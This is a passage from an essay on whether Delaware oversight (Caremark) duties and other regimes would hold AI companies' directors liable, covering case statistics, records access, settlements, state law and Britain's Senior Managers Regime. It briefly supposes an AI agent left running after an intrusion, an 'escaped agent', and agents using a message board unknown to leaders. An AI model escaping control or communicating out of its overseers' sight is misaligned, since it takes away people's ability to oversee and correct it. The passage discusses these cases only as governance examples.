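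A good claim can fail because too few directors are conflicted. If the banker's company has eight directors and only the three on the safety committee saw the September report, the shareholder is one short of the four she needs. She might add the chief executive, if he knew about the intrusion and let the agent keep running. LexBlog describes a case over the financial company B. Riley that the court dismissed even though three directors were clearly conflicted. Directors who joined after the disaster also count toward the board's total, and they have nothing to fear from the suit. A committee that keeps a warning to itself may therefore protect every director, including its own members.

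The directors then ask the court to dismiss the case. The company can insist that every record it handed over counts as part of the complaint, so a shareholder can't quote one alarming slide and omit the minutes showing how the board responded.

### How many claims survive?

*Three Lessons From Three Years of Post-'Marchand' Caselaw* (Stuhlmiller and Mammarella, 2022) counted 21 published trial-court rulings on motions to dismiss oversight claims between June 2019, when the Delaware Supreme Court decided *Marchand*, and November 2022. Five claims survived, four in the first nine rulings and one, against Boeing's directors, in the next 12.

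The two lawyers suggest that the success rate may have fallen because boards improved their risk procedures after *Marchand*. The fall may also be chance, since the numbers are so small. Claims over Teligent, Regions and eXp have survived since the count, so the rate may have changed again. But all five surviving claims in the count involved some regulatory violation, so a shareholder's claim seems less likely to survive if the AI company broke no law.

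Before *Marchand*, oversight claims survived a motion to dismiss even more rarely. Pollman (2019) writes in *Corporate Oversight and Disobedience* that only a small handful had done so in more than a decade. Shareholders still sue, and Shapira (2025) writes in *Conceptualizing Caremark* that virtually every corporate fiasco now leads to an oversight suit.

If a claim survives the motion to dismiss, the shareholder can demand emails and question witnesses, and both sides face pressure to settle, but the directors have not been found liable. The Meta case was the first oversight claim to reach a trial, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta's $190 Million Settlement Gets Approval* (2026), so no Delaware director had previously lost such a claim at trial. The trial began on 16 July 2025, and the case settled after one day of testimony.

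### What shareholders can no longer see

Delaware narrowed shareholders' access to company records on 25 March 2025. Its courts had gradually extended inspection from formal documents to emails and texts, according to Cooley's *Delaware Amends Section 220* (2025). Shareholders can now inspect only the formal records that the statute lists, including minutes, materials from board and committee meetings, and questionnaires about directors' independence. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Recent Updates on Section 220 Demands* (2025) notes that the list does not include informal emails.

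Goodwin's *What Are Books and Records?* (2025) describes two exceptions. A court may order other records if the company doesn't have basic ones such as board minutes, or if the shareholder shows with unusually strong evidence that she has a compelling need for a specific record. Cooley wonders whether courts will apply the second exception so often that the rule has little effect. That is possible because, as Macey (2026) notes, the judges who must apply Delaware's recent legislation strongly opposed it.

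We can learn little from the first ruling, *Moran v. Unation* in December 2025. The company never appeared in court, so the judge accepted everything the shareholder alleged, according to A&O Shearman's *Court Of Chancery Issues First Decision Interpreting Amended Section 220*. That shareholder was also unusual because he was the company's former chief executive and held the most shares.

The amendments probably don't make it much harder to claim that a board had no reporting system. Marchand made his case against Blue Bell's directors largely from what the minutes didn't mention, and shareholders can still get minutes. The amendments are a bigger obstacle to claims that directors ignored a red flag, because the warning may have reached them by email. At a company like eXp, a shareholder might now receive the minutes that played down a woman's complaint but not the email she had written to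 directors. Teligent's damaging emails were available because an administrator already controlled the company's files. An ordinary shareholder would struggle to get such emails before suing.

At the banker's company, an engineer wrote to the safety committee that a hacking score was 55, not 30. A shareholder can probably see his email if the committee discusses it at a meeting and includes it in the papers, but probably not if the chair deals with it in private messages. Private messages, which a cautious lawyer might prefer, would leave the directors without minutes showing that they responded. Minutes like that helped Boeing's directors win in 2026.

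How much the amendments matter depends partly on why claims began to survive in 2019. *A New Caremark Era* (Shapira, 2021) credits access to records, which let shareholders show that a board had never discussed a critical danger or had known about it and done nothing. If that is right, fewer claims should survive from now on. *Caremark's Politics* (Fiegenbaum, 2025) argues that Delaware was responding to younger shareholders, who care more about a company's effect on society. If so, the judges' attitude may matter more than the records. Neither explanation easily accounts for the fall in the success rate after August 2020, when shareholders still had wide access to records and younger people were still investing.

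### What Boeing's and Meta's directors paid

The Boeing settlement was the largest ever in a Delaware oversight case, according to Cooley's *Delaware Chancery Reaffirms Challenges In Pleading a Caremark Case*. The Boeing terms in the table come from Bloomberg Law's *Boeing Directors Agree to $237.5 Million 737 Max Settlement* (2021) and Carrier Management (2021). The Meta terms come from Bloomberg Law's *Meta Settles Cambridge Scandal for $190M* (2026), Insurance Journal (2025) and KSL's *Zuckerberg, Meta directors agree to $190M settlement of shareholder privacy case*.

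| | Boeing (2021) | Meta (agreed 2025, approved 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| What the shareholders complained about | Neglect of safety before and after two crashes, which killed 346 people and cost the company more than $20 billion | Failure to stop privacy violations at Facebook, and a $5 billion settlement with a federal regulator that allegedly shielded Mark Zuckerberg |
| Sum | $237.5 million | $190 million, after the shareholders had sought at least $7 billion |
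| Who paid | The directors' and officers' insurers | Insurers |
| Who received it | Boeing, minus up to $29.7 million for the shareholders' lawyers | Meta |
| Main reforms | A chief executive who doesn't also chair the board, another director with safety or aviation experience, an ombudsperson for at least five years, and annual public safety reports | A code of conduct for directors, and new policies on insider trading and whistleblowers |

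Boeing's directors settled without admitting wrongdoing, and the settlement was just over 1% of what the crashes had cost the company. Meta's settlement was less than 3% of what its shareholders had sought.

Companies buy liability insurance for their directors and officers. Delaware doesn't let a company reimburse directors for damages they owe the company itself, but it lets the company pay the premiums. Policies typically exclude deliberate wrongdoing only after a court has made a final finding of it. Directors therefore have a strong reason to settle before judgment, and so do shareholders, who would otherwise have to collect from individuals. Aneiros and Woody (2023) expect more oversight claims to put pressure on this insurance. If insurers began to exclude damage by AI agents, directors might take more notice of that than of another court ruling.

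Most derivative settlements bring the company no money. *Parallel Derivative Action Settlement Outcomes* (Bulan, Davis and Hingorani, 2026) examined 164 settlements between 2019 and mid-2026. Only 24% included a payment to the company, and the median payment was $9.2 million. But 93% included governance reforms, such as extra independent directors or compulsory reports to a committee. When the company got no money, the shareholders' lawyers still received a median of $0.8 million. The sample covers only derivative suits that ran alongside an investors' class action over misleading statements, so it may not represent suits over physical injuries.

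In 2017, the home-improvement chain Home Depot settled a suit over a data breach on such terms. It paid $1.125 million in legal fees and agreed, among other things, to write down its security chief's duties, run regular cyberattack simulations, and monitor its network for intrusions, according to Delaware Lawyer (2020). An AI developer could adopt the same three measures before it is sued, to prepare for an escaped agent.

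### Where the company is incorporated

Directors outside Delaware may be even safer from liability. In *Trimm v. Kelly*, shareholders said that Starbucks' directors had utterly failed to oversee whether the company obeyed federal labour law. The trial court let the case proceed, but the Washington Court of Appeals ordered it dismissed in *Joe W. Trimm Et Ano, V. Starbucks Corporation* (2025) because the shareholders had neither asked the board to sue nor shown that asking would be futile.

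Washington uses Delaware's test for demand futility, but its exculpation rule is different. The court said the shareholders had to allege that a majority of the directors had engaged in intentional misconduct or knowingly violated the law. Beresford Booth's *What Is A Caremark Claim?* (2026) concludes that this may be harder to meet than Delaware's bad-faith standard. The shareholders' own complaint described three committees responsible for labour matters and several meetings where directors had discussed those matters.

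The court did not decide whether Washington recognises oversight claims, and the shareholders may sue again if they first ask the board to act. Beresford Booth's *Washington Updates its Demand Futility Standard* notes that the opinion's influence on later cases is uncertain because it is unpublished. The opinion still matters for AI because Microsoft is a Washington company. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, was one of the Starbucks defendants.

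| State | How the rules differ from Delaware's | AI companies incorporated there |
|---|---|---|
| Washington | Courts haven't decided whether oversight claims exist. A shareholder may have to show intentional misconduct or a knowing violation of law. | Microsoft |
| Nevada | Unless the charter says otherwise, directors and officers owe damages only for intentional misconduct, fraud or a knowing violation of law. | xAI, when it was founded in 2023 |
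| Texas | Shareholders must nearly always ask the board to sue first. Under a 2025 law, those of a listed company must also prove fraud, intentional misconduct, a knowing violation of law or an act beyond the company's powers, and the company may require them to hold up to 3% of its shares. | Tesla, and SpaceX, which bought xAI in 2026 |
| California | By 2019 only two reported appeal decisions had mentioned *Caremark*, according to *Does Caremark Apply To California Corporations?* (2019). | Apple |

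OpenAI's operating company, Anthropic and Alphabet are all Delaware companies, but companies can reincorporate elsewhere. *Corporate Flight from Delaware* (2026), by ATRA, a lobby group that campaigns against what it sees as excessive lawsuits, criticises the amount of shareholder litigation in the state.

The differences between the states matter most when a danger involves no violation of law, where even Delaware's rule is unsettled. In Nevada or Texas, the shareholder couldn't point to a knowing violation of law, so she would have to persuade a court that the directors committed intentional misconduct by deliberately not asking about the danger. A 3% ownership threshold would also stop most shareholders from suing, since at a company worth $1 trillion they would need shares worth $30 billion.

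### Do boards behave differently?

Shapira argues that the duty improves the flow of information inside companies and helps the market punish misconduct, even when directors pay no damages. A court can publish what a board knew and when, which hurts the directors' reputations, and lawyers then warn other boards not to make the same mistakes.

In *Oversizing Caremark*, Shiman (2025) examines all of Delaware's oversight cases and calls the supposed revolution in oversight law "more rhetoric than reality". He finds that courts rarely hold directors liable, but says that the apparent demand for more compliance has still changed boardroom practice. If directors overestimate their risk of being sued, the duty may influence them more than its record in court would justify. That influence could fade once enough directors learn how rarely courts impose liability.

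Critics worry that boards mostly change their paperwork. After Boeing's directors won in August 2026, Cooley advised that strong records can help a board even at the inspection stage, before anyone has sued. That is sound legal advice, but a board can improve its minutes without making the company safer.

Boeing's reforms are ambiguous evidence, since the door plug came off despite them but they may have prevented other accidents. The lawsuit also wasn't their only cause, because Mondaq reports that they came partly from agreements with the Justice Department and the aviation regulator. One reform, an ombudsperson, gave employees another route to management but not necessarily to the board, since the ombudsperson reported to Boeing's chief aerospace safety officer, according to Lieff Cabraser's *The Boeing Company Shareholder Derivative Litigation*.

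Economists have tried to measure deterrence by studying "universal demand" laws, which 23 states adopted between 1989 and 2005. These laws require every shareholder to ask the board before bringing a derivative suit. If the laws reduce the threat of lawsuits, researchers can estimate the effect of that threat by comparing how companies behave before and after the laws are adopted.

*Does Litigation Risk Deter Insider Trading?* (Agrawal, Adhikari and Sharma, 2025) found that executives and directors made more profitable trades in their own companies' shares after the laws passed, and sold more before bad earnings news. This suggests that the threat of a suit had restrained them. *Shareholder Litigation and Corporate Innovation* (Lin, Liu and Manso, 2018) found that companies spent more on research and produced more valuable patents after the laws passed, which suggests that lawsuits also discourage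 useful risks.

Both results depend on the assumption that the laws made lawsuits less of a threat. Donelson, Kettell and colleagues (2022), in *The need to validate exogenous shocks*, tested this for 1996 to 2015 and found that the laws had no meaningful effect on derivative litigation and no effect on aggressive accounting or executive pay. Managers may have felt safer even though shareholders sued as often as before, but that possibility is a weak basis for claims about deterrence. None of the three studies measured whether fewer people got hurt, so there is no good evidence on whether the oversight duty makes companies safer.

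Even a duty that deterred well would do little for victims after a disaster. The settlement over the Boeing crashes went to Boeing, and the families of those who died got nothing from it.

### Britain's senior bank managers

Under Britain's Senior Managers Regime, which has applied to banks since 2016, regulators must approve the people who hold a bank's most important posts. Each has a written statement of responsibilities. If the bank breaks a rule in a manager's area, the regulators can fine or ban that manager, but they must prove that he or she didn't take reasonable steps to prevent it. They don't have to prove bad faith. The regime also covers the non-executives who chair the board and its main committees, but most other non-executives don't need approval.

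The first case under the regime involved Jes Staley, the chief executive of Barclays, who tried in 2016 to identify the whistleblower behind an anonymous letter criticising someone the bank had recently hired. In 2018 the regulators fined him £642,430, but he kept his job.

A 2023 case was closer to AI safety. In April 2018 the bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer system, which failed and left many of them unable to use their accounts. Regulators fined TSB £48.65 million, and later fined its chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620. They found that he hadn't done enough to check whether the supplier that built and ran the system was ready. He had relied too heavily on its assurances, much as an AI developer's security chief might rely on an engineer's promise that a test environment is sealed. Nobody accused Abarca of acting in bad faith, which a Delaware shareholder would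 have had to prove to hold him liable.

Evidence of the regime's wider effect is thin. In a 2020 evaluation by the Prudential Regulation Authority, one of the two bank regulators, about 95% of the firms surveyed said the regime had improved individual behaviour. But they were answering their own regulator, and few would tell it that its flagship reform had failed. The evaluation also didn't compare them with similar banks outside the regime. Fines have been rare, so the regime may work mainly by making people write down who is responsible for what. Banks complain about the paperwork, and in 2025 the government proposed to lighten it.

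An AI version of the British rule would probably have helped at OpenAI in early July 2026, when, by the company's account, the leaders responsible for its response didn't know about the agents' message board. Not knowing would help those leaders against an oversight claim in Delaware, but under the British rule a regulator could ask what steps they had taken to make sure such news reached them.
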